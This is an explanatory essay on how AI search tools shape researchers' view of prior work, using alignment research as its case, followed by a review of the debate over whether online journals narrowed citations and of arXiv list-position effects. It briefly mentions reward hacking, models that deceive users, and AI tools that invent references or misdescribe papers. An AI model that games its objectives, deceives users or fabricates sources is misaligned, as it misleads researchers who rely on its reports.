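# AI-assisted literature search and researchers' picture of prior work, with AI alignment as the main case

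## How researchers learn what has already been done

Before starting a project, a researcher needs a picture of prior work, meaning some idea of what others in the field have tried, what they managed to show, what they still argue about and what nobody has done yet. Nobody builds this picture by reading everything. PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, grows by more than 100,000 articles a month, according to MIDAS's *Literature Review with AI*, part of a guide for researchers at the University of Michigan. A systematic review, which tries to find and screen every relevant study, often takes six to twelve months. So researchers rely on search engines, recommendations, colleagues and other people's reviews, and increasingly on AI systems that find papers and summarize them.

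Most searches are far less ambitious than a systematic review. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), a comparison of literature searches by people and by language models, describes a researcher new to a field who wants to know quickly whether anyone has already pursued an idea. An AI search suits that person well, but a newcomer will find it hard to notice what the answer leaves out. Such tools may also send everybody to the same few works, and a short AI-written account may make an idea look more settled, more ignored or more discredited than it is.

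### From publication to belief

A work must pass through five steps to reach a reader via a search tool, and it can drop out at any of them. First, the tool's operator has to include it in the index, the collection of records that the tool can search. The tool's coverage is the share of relevant works that are in the index. A query then has to retrieve the work, and a search's recall is the share of all relevant works that it returns. Third, the tool ranks the results, often favouring works that already have many citations. A person, or a language model working for that person, then selects a handful to open or cite. The last step is the summary, a sentence or a paragraph that is all many readers will ever see of the work.

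Suppose that 200 works bear on a question. The index holds 120 of them (60% coverage), the query returns 40 (20% recall), and the finished review cites 10. A reader of the review sees 5% of the relevant literature and no sign of the other 190 works. Those works were missed for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Eighty were never in the index, so rewording the query cannot find them; that takes another tool or a person who happens to know them. Another 80 were in the index but did not match the query. The remaining 30 were in the results, and anyone who read the whole list would have found them.

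Ten well-chosen works can give a fair account of 200, even though they are only 5% of the total, and human reviewers also leave out a great deal. But the reader usually can't tell how the ten were chosen. Suppose 20 of the 200 works dispute the idea in question. A random draw of ten would miss all 20 about a third of the time. Real selection isn't random, and the chance of missing every critic is higher if the critics have fewer citations or publish somewhere the index doesn't cover.

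Summaries also lose information. According to MIDAS, they usually keep the headline finding but tend to drop the limitations, the sample size and the conditions under which a method worked, without marking the omission. Authors' own abstracts have some of the same weakness. Google Scholar's *Quick Read* (2026) describes a feature that partly addresses this by giving a short presentation of a paper with a section for caveats. Google builds the presentation around the user's query, so two people with different questions may get rather different accounts of the same paper.

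### How the tools search

Keyword search is the easiest method to reason about. For every word, the tool keeps a list of the records that contain it, and it answers a query such as "reward hacking AND language model" by finding the records that appear on all the lists. Librarians call queries that use AND, OR and NOT "Boolean queries". A keyword search misses papers that use only a different term for the same thing. For example, AI researchers use both "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for a system that scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted.

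Embedding search, which vendors usually call semantic search, avoids this problem by comparing the meanings of texts. A language model converts each text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The tool converts the query into a vector too, then finds the documents whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product q · d of the query vector q and the document vector d, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A query about reward hacking can therefore find a paper on specification gaming that never uses the phrase "reward hacking".

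A Boolean search has a definite number of results, because a record either satisfies the query or doesn't, and a researcher could take a very small number as a hint that few people had worked on the topic. Researchers lose that hint with embeddings, because every document has some degree of similarity to every query and the length of the list depends on where the tool's designers put the cut-off. Many products combine the two methods. Tay (2026), in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?*, warns against treating hit counts in hybrids such as JSTOR's Dynamic Search and Consensus like those from a traditional database.

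In a halfway arrangement, a language model turns the user's plain question into a Boolean query. Scopus, a large citation database, has worked this way and is now adding embedding retrieval, according to Tay (2026), in *AI Search capabilities in Scopus are expanding*. The type of query affects the results. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, ran four widely accessible AI tools sixteen times in all, kept at most 20 records from each run and compared them with a librarian's search of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Plain-language prompts often produced too few records and overlapped little with the librarian's set. Boolean queries gave more records that Kudelka could trace and check, but repeated runs still didn't reliably produce the same set. The audit was small and covered only the search stage, but it suggests that even when every paper on a list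 is real, the selection may be partly due to chance.

A language model that answers from memory alone can invent references. Research tools therefore usually search before writing, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The tool puts the best-matching passages into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The cited papers are then much more likely to exist, but the answer will still lack any papers the search missed, and the model can still misdescribe the ones it has. Google's NotebookLM is an extreme case, since it answers only from documents the user uploads. MIDAS points out that NotebookLM doesn't warn users when they have left out an important study.

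Deep-research agents repeat this cycle many times. An agent breaks the question into sub-questions, searches on each, opens some of the results, uses them to choose the next search and, after some minutes, writes a cited report. The agent picks up the field's terms as it reads, so a user's poor choice of words can matter less. But because earlier results guide later searches, the agent can also stay within whichever cluster of papers it found first. The user also hands over both the selection and the summary of papers, whereas someone with a results list can see what they are choosing not to open.

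The tools also differ in what they search. The figure for Asta below comes from MIDAS, and those for Elicit are the company's own.

| Tool | What it searches | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar, Scholar Labs | Google's scholarly index | Ranked papers, with query-based summaries of some |
| Scopus, Web of Science | Each database's own curated records | Ranked papers, with AI search options |
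| Asta | Semantic Scholar, over 215 million papers | Papers and cited answers |
| Elicit | 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials | Paper lists, data tables, cited reports |
| Consensus | Mainly peer-reviewed studies | Summary cards and syntheses |
| Research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity | The web, including scholarly sources | Long cited reports or answers |

The size of an index is a poor guide to what a search of it will find. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of these products, concludes that Elicit has shown higher precision than completed systematic searches but lower sensitivity (also called recall). A larger share of its results were relevant, but it found a smaller share of the relevant papers. This makes it well suited to finding a few good papers quickly, but poorly suited to checking whether another paper contradicts them.

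### Alignment research and where it appears

AI alignment is the study of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some researchers work on theory, studying how a system might come to pursue goals its developers never chose. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train models in new ways, test whether they deceive their users, or examine their internal workings for signs of what they are computing. The field is young, and its researchers have never settled on one place to publish.

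Researchers post many papers on arXiv, a free server that doesn't require peer review, and some of those papers later appear at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. AI companies also publish a good deal of research on their own websites. Other work appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where researchers propose ideas, report small experiments and argue about both in the comments. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (roughly, how to get a model to report what it knows even when a false answer would look better) in a shared online document, which it announced on the forums. Work that appears only on forums or laboratory websites can be called the forum literature, and scholarly databases cover it unevenly. A single idea may also appear in differing versions as a forum post,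 a preprint and a conference paper, with the best objection posted under only one of them.

### Established, neglected, refuted

People come away from a literature review with a conclusion about an idea, and rarely remember a list of papers. The conclusion is usually one of three, and each needs a different kind of support.

An idea is established when several independent groups have run tests it could have failed, and it has held up across the conditions it is supposed to cover. The main evidence is replications, along with a search for contrary results that was wide enough to be likely to find them if they existed. Citation counts are a weak substitute, because people may cite a paper for its definitions, as background, or to disagree with it.

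An idea is neglected when few people have worked on it relative to how important or promising it looks. A claim of neglect is therefore only as reliable as the coverage and recall of the search behind it. An empty results page supports the claim only if there are grounds for thinking the search would have found the work if it existed. That requires searching under the idea's other names, in more than one index and in the places where the field publishes informally. Asking someone who works on the topic also helps, because researchers may have tried the idea, failed and never written it up.

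An idea is refuted when a sound argument or test counts against the version its defenders actually hold, and the result still stands after they have replied and other people have tried to repeat it. In mathematics one valid counterexample is enough, but refuting a training method takes more, because a failed experiment may only show that one version of the method failed on one model. A contrasting citation, which disputes the cited work or contrasts its own result with it, is a good reason to read both papers, but it doesn't establish which one is right.

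All of these verdicts are harder to reach in alignment than in, say, chemistry. Many alignment claims concern systems more capable than any that researchers can test today, so experiments on present models provide only indirect evidence about them. "Untested" is often the accurate verdict, but a short summary can easily change it to one of the other three.

### How much scientists use AI to find and read papers

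Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used some form of AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, gives the full split: 46.6% used AI tools intensively in their research, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes and 7.2% rarely or never. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a global survey in which the share of researchers using AI tools for their work rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025.

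Those figures cover coding and writing as well as literature work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), a more recent study from OpenAI, comes closer to separating these uses. It analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing together made up over half of the average scientist's messages. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, puts reading and learning, the largest category, at 28% and writing and communication at 27%. Reading and learning is still broader than literature search, since it presumably includes requests to explain a paper the scientist already has. The sample was also limited to scientists who had signed up for the plan, and software sorted the messages without any researcher reading them.

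According to 智东西, 68% of the scientists in the same data had used the tools to explore or refine research ideas, and in about 23% of the messages about ideas they asked ChatGPT to propose the research question. A mistaken belief about what others have done could therefore enter a project when the question is chosen, before anyone has run a proper search.

A larger survey by the publisher Springer Nature, with over 10,400 responses, asked about using AI to gather information, but grouped this with editing. According to Nature Japan's press release on the results, *若手研究者が牽引する、研究活動におけるAIを起点とした情報の発見・探索への転換* (2026), about 48% of early-career researchers said they frequently used AI for these purposes, compared with about 34% of established researchers. General-purpose models made up 75.9% of the AI tools that respondents named, so a good deal of AI-assisted searching probably happens in ordinary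 chatbots rather than in the specialist products that librarians evaluate.

Surveys may also undercount AI use. Smith (2026) observes in *How AI Shapes Research Beyond the Chatbot* that people asked about AI tend to think of chatbots and may not count a search engine that ranks results by meaning or software that screens abstracts for a review.

Interviews give a better sense of how people use AI for this work. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), people who work with drug-development studies mostly used AI to write search strings or to get a first overview of a topic. Several checked its output against the original papers because they had come across invented publications and inaccurate summaries. One had largely replaced manual searching with AI, while another had stopped using it to find literature because too many of the sources it gave did not exist.

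## Did online journals narrow what scientists cite?

Scholarly journals began to move online in the mid-1990s, and within about ten years researchers in most fields could search online for articles they used to look up in a library. In 2008 the sociologist James Evans reported that scientists were drawing on a narrower range of work, although many people had expected online access to widen it. Three information scientists in Montreal replied within months that citations were spreading over more papers.

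There is fairly good evidence that citations spread out over these years, although part of the spread comes from how people measure it. It is much less clear whether citations would have spread further without online access. The most careful check, in economics and business, found no sign that they would have.

### Three measures of concentration

Citation concentration is the degree to which citations go to few works instead of many. Take ten papers with 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0 citations, which makes 100 in all. The two sides in the dispute relied mainly on these measures:

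| Measure | How to work it out | These ten papers | In a more concentrated literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers cited at all | Papers with at least one citation, divided by all papers | 80% | Lower |
| Share of papers needed for 80% of citations | Count down from the most cited paper until the total reaches 80% | 40% (four papers) | Lower |
| Herfindahl index | Square each paper's share of the citations and add up the squares | 0.23 | Higher |

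The Herfindahl index, H = Σsᵢ², comes from economics, where competition authorities use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. If N papers are cited equally often, H is 1/N. An index of 0.23 therefore falls between the values for four and five equally cited papers, even though eight papers in the example have citations.

Uncited papers add nothing to the index, because the square of zero is zero. If the field published another thousand papers that nobody cited, H would stay at 0.23, while the share of papers cited at all would drop from 80% to under 1%. The measures can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same literature, and much of the later argument depended on this.

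### What Evans found

*Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) combined two sets of records. Citation indexes going back to 1945 supplied the references in articles from about 6,000 of the most cited journals. A directory called Fulltext Sources Online listed which journals were available electronically, who provided them, and how many years of back issues were included. The combined data covered 26,002,796 articles whose journals had come online by 2006, plus another eight million articles that cited them.

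Evans compared each journal, and each subfield, only with itself as more of its issues came online, because the journals that went online early may have been unusual in other ways. For every year he measured the average age of the cited works, the number of distinct articles and journals among them, and the Herfindahl index of the citations, usually counting works from the previous 20 years. He estimated how these measures changed with the number of years of issues that had been online a year earlier, when the authors were presumably writing. His models allowed for the calendar year, the length of the citing articles and the length of their reference lists. For the age of citations, he also allowed for how old the words in the titles were, in case scientists were citing newer work because they had moved to newer subjects.

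Each additional year of issues available online was associated with references about a month (0.088 years) more recent, and each additional year of free access was associated with 14% fewer distinct articles cited.

The most striking figures in the paper are projections rather than observed changes. Evans calculated them by applying his estimates to a journal or subfield with average values. With five more years of both free and commercial access, the number of distinct articles cited in such a journal would fall from 600 to 200. In such a subfield, the number of articles cited would fall from 25,000 to 15,000 and the number of journals from 19 to 16.

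The figure for concentration is also a projection. Ten more years of commercial access would raise the Herfindahl index within an average journal from 0.088 to 0.105 (the match with the earlier 0.088 is a coincidence). That is a rise of nearly 20%, but it is only equivalent to spreading citations evenly over between nine and ten articles instead of about eleven. The rise is also small compared with the differences between journals, whose indexes had a standard deviation of 0.195.

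Free access only partly fit the pattern. It slightly lowered the concentration of citations within journals, but raised it slightly among a subfield's articles and substantially among its journals. Evans concluded that online access changes citing in the same way whatever its source, which seems a bit strong given the lower concentration within journals.

### Browsing and searching

Evans's explanation was that people use print and online journals differently. Libraries shelve printed journals by title and date, and the main guide to an issue is its table of contents. Someone looking for one article passes many others, some old or only loosely related, and may cite a few. Online archives usually offer a search box first. A search returns articles on the topic, sorted by relevance or date, so the reader skips nearly everything else. The reader can then follow links in each article's reference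 list to the works its authors considered important.

Researchers who can easily see what their colleagues cite may well cite the same things. This would be cumulative advantage, where works attract citations partly because they already have them. Evans thought this would help a field agree faster, but that researchers might quickly forget findings that weren't accepted early. He also suggested that poor indexing had been one of print's main advantages, because it led researchers through articles they weren't looking for.

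His estimates fit this explanation in one respect. Each additional year of online issues was associated with a 9% drop in the number of articles cited from the most recent year, compared with a 7% drop for articles from the past 20 or 30 years. Narrowing was somewhat stronger for the newest work, on which a field has had the least time to form an opinion.

Evans's data don't record how anybody found a paper. He counted a journal as online whether its readers searched it, browsed it on screen or kept using the library's print copy. He relied on other people's studies of library use to claim that researchers were browsing less and searching more, and he inferred that this change affected what they cited. That explanation is plausible, but his regressions don't test it.

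### The long-run trend

The reply from Montreal used much simpler methods. In *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) counted the citations that each of more than 27 million papers received in the years just after publication. They then applied all three measures to each year's papers.

In the natural sciences and engineering, 23% of papers from 1990 received 80% of the citations. For papers from 2005, the share was 28%. It rose from 24% to 33% in medicine and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. Papers also became more likely to be cited. Around 1970, about half were cited within two years, compared with 80% of 2005 papers in medicine, 60% in the natural sciences and engineering, and 55% in the social sciences. The humanities were an exception, with 7.2% of papers receiving 80% of citations in 2005 and no clear trend, perhaps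 because scholars there cite so many books.

The Herfindahl index also fell, except during the two World Wars and a short period in the late 1980s. It rose during the wars because fewer papers came out and researchers had fewer to choose from, not necessarily because they became less adventurous. Larivière and colleagues acknowledge that the index's long decline simply reflects the growing number of papers that scientists publish and cite.

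*Literature Citations in the Internet Era* (2009), by Gingras, Larivière and Archambault, disputed Evans's claims about both the age and the concentration of citations. It appeared in *Science*, which had also published Evans's paper. In science and engineering, the median age of references had risen from 4.5 years in 1955 to more than seven in 2004. In nuclear physics and astrophysics, where online access came earliest, references got younger for some years in the 1990s and then older again from 2000 to 2007. Gingras and his colleagues took this to mean that Evans had measured a temporary effect of newly available material.

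None of this tests the effect of online access, and Larivière and colleagues say that their data don't include online availability. They still concluded that the effect Evans reported must be either marginal or an artefact, because most journals were online by then and concentration was falling. That doesn't follow, since citations could have become less concentrated for other reasons while online access slowed the change.

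### How concentration can fall and still be higher than it would have been

In his reply to the letter, Evans agreed that citations had been getting older and more dispersed. He claimed that online access had narrowed citations relative to what "would have occurred" if the journals had stayed offline. More authors and universities produce more research, which spreads citations out, and online access could partly offset that spread without reversing it.

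Suppose a field's citations are at first spread evenly over 100 papers, so the Herfindahl index is 1/100, or 0.01. The field grows, and without online search its citations ten years later would be spread evenly over 400 papers, giving an index of 0.0025. But everyone now searches online and finds the same papers, so the citations are spread evenly over only 200 and the index is 0.005. Concentration has halved over the ten years, but it is twice what it would have been without online search.

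The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, noted at the time that each result made sense in theory. Attention will narrow if people follow citations to work that is already well cited, but easier retrieval should bring more relevant papers within reach. Both effects could be happening at once.

Larivière and colleagues only had to count, but Evans's figure of 400 depends on his estimate of what would have happened without online journals. His projections are large enough to raise some doubt. If five more years of access cut the number of distinct articles cited in a journal by two thirds, other causes would have to triple that number just to keep it level, which is a lot to expect from ordinary growth in the literature. A much smaller effect would be easier to reconcile with the long-run trend.

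### Uncited papers and growing totals

Even the long-run trend depends on what researchers count. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) compared two methods in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*. The first starts with all the papers published in a given year and counts the citations they later receive. The second starts with the reference lists from a given year and looks back at the works they cite, which leaves out uncited papers unless the researcher adds them back.

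They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper out of very many has them all. Between 1980 and 2020, the coefficient fell by 5% to 8% with either method when they included uncited papers. When they excluded those papers, the method based on reference lists showed a rise of 4% to 7%. Meanwhile, the share of papers with no citations within ten years, excluding self-citations, fell from 34% for papers from 1980 to 11% for papers from 2010.

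A small example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose a field publishes ten papers, of which five get ten citations each and five get none. Some years later it publishes another ten, of which five again get ten citations each, but four now get one each and only one gets none. Among all ten papers, the Gini coefficient has fallen from 0.50 to 0.43 because fewer papers are uncited. Among only the cited papers, it has risen from 0 to 0.37 because that group now includes four papers with one citation each, while the top five still have ten each.

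Kozlowski and colleagues argue for including uncited papers because journals accepted them and they are part of the scholarly record. That seems right for measuring how widely a field uses its own output. Their suggestion that it also helps us understand Evans's result is less convincing. Evans used the Herfindahl index, which falls from 0.20 to 0.17 in the example. A paper's first citation always lowers the index if nothing else changes, so leaving out uncited papers can't by itself explain why Evans found an increase.

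Kozlowski and colleagues found that citation concentration fell mostly between 1990 and somewhere from 2005 to 2010, with stagnation or a rise before and after, depending on the method. They trace much of the fall to the growing number of papers from Europe and Asia, which cite many works that would otherwise have gone uncited. Changes in who publishes can evidently shift these measures a good deal, whatever search tools people use.

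A more basic problem is that the Gini coefficient, the Herfindahl index and the share of papers ever cited all make a literature look more equal as the totals of articles and citations grow. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020) showed this with simulations in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*. If 100 citations are scattered at random over 1,000 papers, about 905 papers get none and the Gini coefficient is about 0.91. If 10,000 citations are scattered the same way, practically every paper gets some and the coefficient falls to about 0.18, even though every paper had an equal chance of being cited both times.

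After correcting for this with real data, Kim and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent recent decline in citation inequality was an artefact. Fewer papers still go uncited than before, and a reader who cares whether a paper gets used at all can welcome that. But the finding undercuts Larivière and colleagues' suggestion that science has become more democratic, if that means scientists now choose what to cite more evenly. It supports Evans less than it may seem to, because showing that an apparent decline was spurious does not show that online access caused an increase.

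### Studies that find rising inequality

Several studies do report growing inequality in citations, though they mostly don't measure whether citation habits changed. Barabási, Song and Wang (2012), in *Handful of papers dominates citation*, looked at papers published in 1990 in five leading journals. The most cited 1% received about 5% of the group's citations in 1991 and about 17% in 2010. They suggest that researchers with limited time increasingly rely on one another to find relevant work. But they followed a single set of papers as it aged. Most papers fade while a few become classics, and this would presumably have happened with print journals too. Showing that science had changed would require comparing the papers of 1990 with, say, those of 1960 at the same ages.

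*The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) is harder to dismiss because it follows whole disciplines year by year and finds a rising Gini coefficient in all of them. It also finds that attention to papers now fades more slowly after its peak. The rising coefficients directly conflict with the falling ones in Kozlowski and colleagues' data. Including different papers in the calculation could produce such a conflict, as the ten-paper example shows, but someone would have to reanalyze the same data to know whether it did.

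Other studies look at how citations are distributed among authors or countries. According to Kozlowski and colleagues, Nielsen and Andersen found in 2021 that the most cited 1% of authors were receiving a growing share of citations. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that this can happen without any change in the distribution among papers. A few authors may write more papers or join more teams. In *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022) compared the text of abstracts with the citations between countries in nearly 20 million papers. They found that the leading countries increasingly get more citations than others doing similar research. This suggests that something besides content affects who gets cited, but it isn't direct evidence on whether online journals were the cause.

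*From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) reports that citations are more unequal among preprints (papers posted before or without peer review) than among journal articles. Alignment researchers rely heavily on preprints, so trends in journals may be a poor guide to their field. But this finding is again about the level of inequality, and preprints differ from journal articles in more than how people find them.

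### A closer look at the online effect

*Does Online Availability Increase Citations?* (2015), by the economists McCabe and Snyder, comes closest to a proper check of Evans's claim. They collected by hand the dates on which individual volumes of 100 economics and business journals came online, and matched these with citations made from 1980 to 2005. They mainly wanted to know whether going online brings an article more citations, but they also asked which articles gained.

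They criticized Evans for allowing for fixed differences between journals but not between volumes of the same journal, and for estimating one time trend for all journals. Citations to a volume rise and then fade as it ages, faster in some journals than in others, and volumes tend to come online in later years and at particular ages. Without enough detail on age in the model, a change that would have occurred anyway can therefore look like an effect of online access. They also criticized the directory Evans used, which missed the first years of online access, contained wrong dates and left out JSTOR, the archive that turned out to matter most in economics.

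These choices made a large difference. A later paper by Evans and Reimer had found that online access raised citations in economics and business by 26%. McCabe and Snyder reproduced a similar result, but the effect disappeared with full controls for age and time. Evans had said in his 2009 reply that narrowing held up in nearly all broad subfields and under various alternative specifications, but those checks predated McCabe and Snyder's criticism.

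Doubling JSTOR subscriptions increased citations by about 10% on average, and the gain was roughly even from the most cited articles to fairly obscure ones. The estimates for the least cited fifth were too noisy to be very informative, so McCabe and Snyder also looked at the share of articles in each volume that received any citations. For articles from 1956 to 1965, a 10% increase in subscriptions was associated with an increase of nearly 2% in that share. The effect was weaker for newer articles and disappeared for the newest. Elsevier's platform, ScienceDirect, had no measurable effect.

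In economics and business, online access seems to have left the concentration of citations unchanged or reduced it slightly. This counts against Evans, but the evidence comes from 100 prominent journals in two related fields, while Evans covered nearly all of science. Economics may also be a poor test of his mechanism. Economists already had EconLit, a searchable index, so many of them may have switched from browsing to searching before the full text came online. JSTOR would then mostly have saved them a trip to the library. That would explain why old articles gained the most, since they were hard to get and EconLit didn't list any from before 1969.

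Another study of economists, Boppart and Staub's *Online accessibility of academic articles and the diversity of economics* (2012), looked at how broad individual articles were. For each of 45,553 articles from 50 core journals, Boppart and Staub worked out what proportion of the relevant literature had been online a year before publication. One measure of breadth was how often one of an article's references cited another, which on average was true of a quarter of all pairs. Going from no online access to full access cut that proportion by 6.7 percentage points, so authors were drawing on literatures with fewer links between them. Articles also covered slightly more fields of economics, as counted by subject codes. The effects were much smaller when Boppart and Staub compared each author's articles only with others by the same author, perhaps because online access had also changed who was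 publishing.

Boppart and Staub note that individual articles can cite more varied work even as citations across the field narrow. If every economist starts citing the same few psychologists, each reference list becomes more varied, but those psychologists' works receive a larger share of the field's citations. Evans later returned to this difference between the individual and the field in work on scientists who use AI.

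### Better choices or following the crowd?

Even if Evans was right about the narrowing, it might be good news. In the post *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?*, Harnad (2008), a leading campaigner for free access to research, argued that scientists used to cite what they could get, which wasn't always the best work, and that they can be more selective once they can get everything. He pointed to astrophysics, where nearly all papers were already free online and reference lists had become a little shorter. He accepted that some bandwagon effect probably existed too, but thought better selection was the likelier explanation. A later version of the post adds that following the crowd may be more common without access, when people copy references to papers they can't read.

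Two letters to *Science* made similar points. Wray suggested that scientists might be wasting less time on irrelevant papers. Von Bartheld, Collin and Güntürkün objected that citation counts can't show that scientists are agreeing sooner, because they ignore why people cite a paper. Evans granted that he had left out those reasons, but replied that nobody had shown that online readers had better judgment, whereas they clearly did see more of what other people considered important. His reply is fair, but it doesn't provide direct evidence of the harm he feared either.

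Researchers could also cite less without reading less. Open Access News (2008) compared Evans's paper with another study in which easier access greatly increased the number of articles that people requested or sampled. Both findings could be true if researchers looked at more papers but were stricter about which ones they cited. This would fit Harnad's account very well, and citation data alone can't rule it out.

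McCabe and Snyder came closest to testing the idea in *Cite Unseen* (2020), though it deals with free access rather than the move from print to screen. In their model, a reader can ignore an article, cite it from its title and abstract alone, or read it and cite it only if it is relevant. Let q be the average chance that an article is relevant, b the benefit of citing a relevant article unread, s the harm to the reader's reputation from citing an irrelevant one, and a the effort and expense of obtaining and reading the text. Citing a relevant article after reading it brings a larger benefit, (1 + θ)b. The average net benefit is then qb − (1 − q)s for citing unread and q(1 + θ)b − a for reading first. No one cites unread unless a is greater than (1 + θ)(1 − q)s. Free access lowers a, so it makes citing unread less common or ends it.

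Free access can raise or lower an article's citations, depending on how good the article is. Suppose 20 people would cite an article unread and 60 would read it before deciding whether to cite it. If it suits only a tenth of its readers, it gets 20 + 6 = 26 citations. If the article then becomes free, all 80 read it, along with seven people who would otherwise have ignored it, and its citations drop to about nine. An article that suits nine readers in ten would go from 74 citations to about 78.

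The data, on more than 200,000 science articles, fit this quite well. Free access reduced citations to articles that had received none or one in an earlier period and increased them for articles that had received 11 or more. Among articles that were also on PubMed Central, a large free archive, citations fell by around 14% for the first group and rose by 11% for the second. This is a kind of narrowing, and some of it would come from people reading papers before they cite them. It also fits poorly with Evans's finding that free access made citations within a journal slightly less concentrated.

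McCabe and Snyder measure quality by the number of earlier citations, which also reflects popularity, so a crowd following well-known papers could produce much the same pattern. But it is harder to explain that way why citations from outside an article's field fell at nearly every level of earlier citation. Outsiders know the field less well and presumably rely more on reputation, so if free access mainly drew researchers to famous papers, outsiders should have cited those papers more. It looks as if some of them had been citing papers they hadn't read, and stopped once they could read them. Separating good judgment from crowd-following more cleanly would require a measure of quality that doesn't depend on citations, such as ratings by experts who don't know how often others have cited each paper.

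## How ranked lists and recommendations steer citations

Researchers can also separate good judgment from following the crowd by studying cases where chance decided which papers people saw first. A few studies have found that papers that land at the top of a list by accident get more readers and, some years later, usually more citations. A search tool that ranks highly cited papers first could therefore widen the gap between them and equally good papers with fewer citations.

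### Cumulative advantage

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "Matthew effect" to the tendency of recognition to go to people who already have it, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. He was mainly writing about credit. When a famous scientist and an unknown one do similar work, the famous one gets most of the recognition. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, turned the idea into a model of citations. If paper i has kᵢ citations, the chance that the next citation goes to it is

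P(i) = (kᵢ + 1) / Σⱼ(kⱼ + 1),

where the sum covers all papers. The added 1 gives uncited papers a chance. A paper with nine citations is five times as likely to receive the next one as a paper with one citation.

In the model, if new papers keep arriving with m references each, the share of papers with k citations eventually falls roughly as k to the power −(2 + 1/m), so a few papers have a great many citations. The model doesn't include quality. Real citations are also very unequal, but that doesn't show that luck explains the inequality, because large differences in quality could produce much the same pattern.

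Luck can produce large differences in citations in the model, though. If two uncited papers receive 100 citations between them under Price's rule, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely. About half the time, one paper ends up with at least three times as many as the other.

Once a paper has a lead, however, Price's rule alone doesn't increase its expected share of citations, but ranking by citation count does. Suppose papers A and B are equally good and answer the same query, but A has five citations and B has four, so the search tool lists A first. Suppose also that the attention a result gets is proportional to r^−0.8, where r is its position in the list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, used this curve to approximate observed click rates. B then gets 0.574 times as much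 attention as A.

If readers respond to both position and existing citations, A's chance of getting the next citation is 6 / (6 + 5 × 0.574), or 68%. If the two papers together gain ten citations a year, they have about 11.8 and 7.2 after one year, which raises A's chance to 73%. By the fifth year it is 80%.

| What readers respond to | A after five years | B after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing citations only (Price's rule) | 32 | 27 |
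| Position only | 37 | 22 |
| Both | 43 | 16 |

These figures are averages and assume that A stays on top. In a real run, B might well get the first two citations, take first place and keep it. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the attention curve. An analysis of web search logs found a much steeper curve, with an exponent of −1.63, which would give B about a third of A's attention.

### When chance decides the order

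The example assumes that a paper's position affects its citations. This is hard to test because good papers may earn high positions, but the physics sections of arXiv provided a way to do it. Every weekday, arXiv announces new papers in roughly the order it received them. The announcements include full abstracts, so only the first two papers fit on a typical screen. After that day, nothing on the site shows where in the list a paper appeared. In 2008, J. P. Dietrich reported that astrophysics papers listed first still averaged about twice as many citations as those in positions 10 to 40.

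This was partly because authors competed for the top of the list. Papers submitted just after the daily deadline of 16:00 US Eastern time appeared first in the next list, and the ten minutes after the deadline brought five times as many astrophysics submissions as any ten-minute period outside the first half hour. Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, tried to remove the effect of this competition. Among 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004, they separated those submitted in the first ten minutes from those submitted more than half an hour after the deadline, whose authors presumably weren't aiming for the top.

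The early papers had a median of 20 citations and the others had nine, so authors who wanted the top spot evidently had a good idea of which papers would do well. But papers by authors who apparently didn't care about position also did better if they happened to land in the first three places, usually because few people had submitted early that day. Those papers had a median of 12 citations, compared with nine for papers in positions 10 to 40.

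This makes self-promotion an unlikely explanation for the remaining advantage, and Dietrich had already ruled out differences between European and North American authors as an explanation. But the papers weren't randomly assigned their places, and somebody who submits at 16:40 may also be hoping for a high one. The sample is also small, with only 147 astrophysics papers reaching first place without an early submission.

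A follow-up study, *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010), found that in two areas of theoretical particle physics, papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations, by almost as much as those at the top. This makes position look more important, because authors seeking attention would normally aim for the top, so ambition is a poor explanation for most of the gain at the end. But in one of the two areas, papers that came last because their authors submitted just before the deadline did better than papers that came last more accidentally. The timing of a submission may therefore reveal something about the paper even when nobody is competing for first place.

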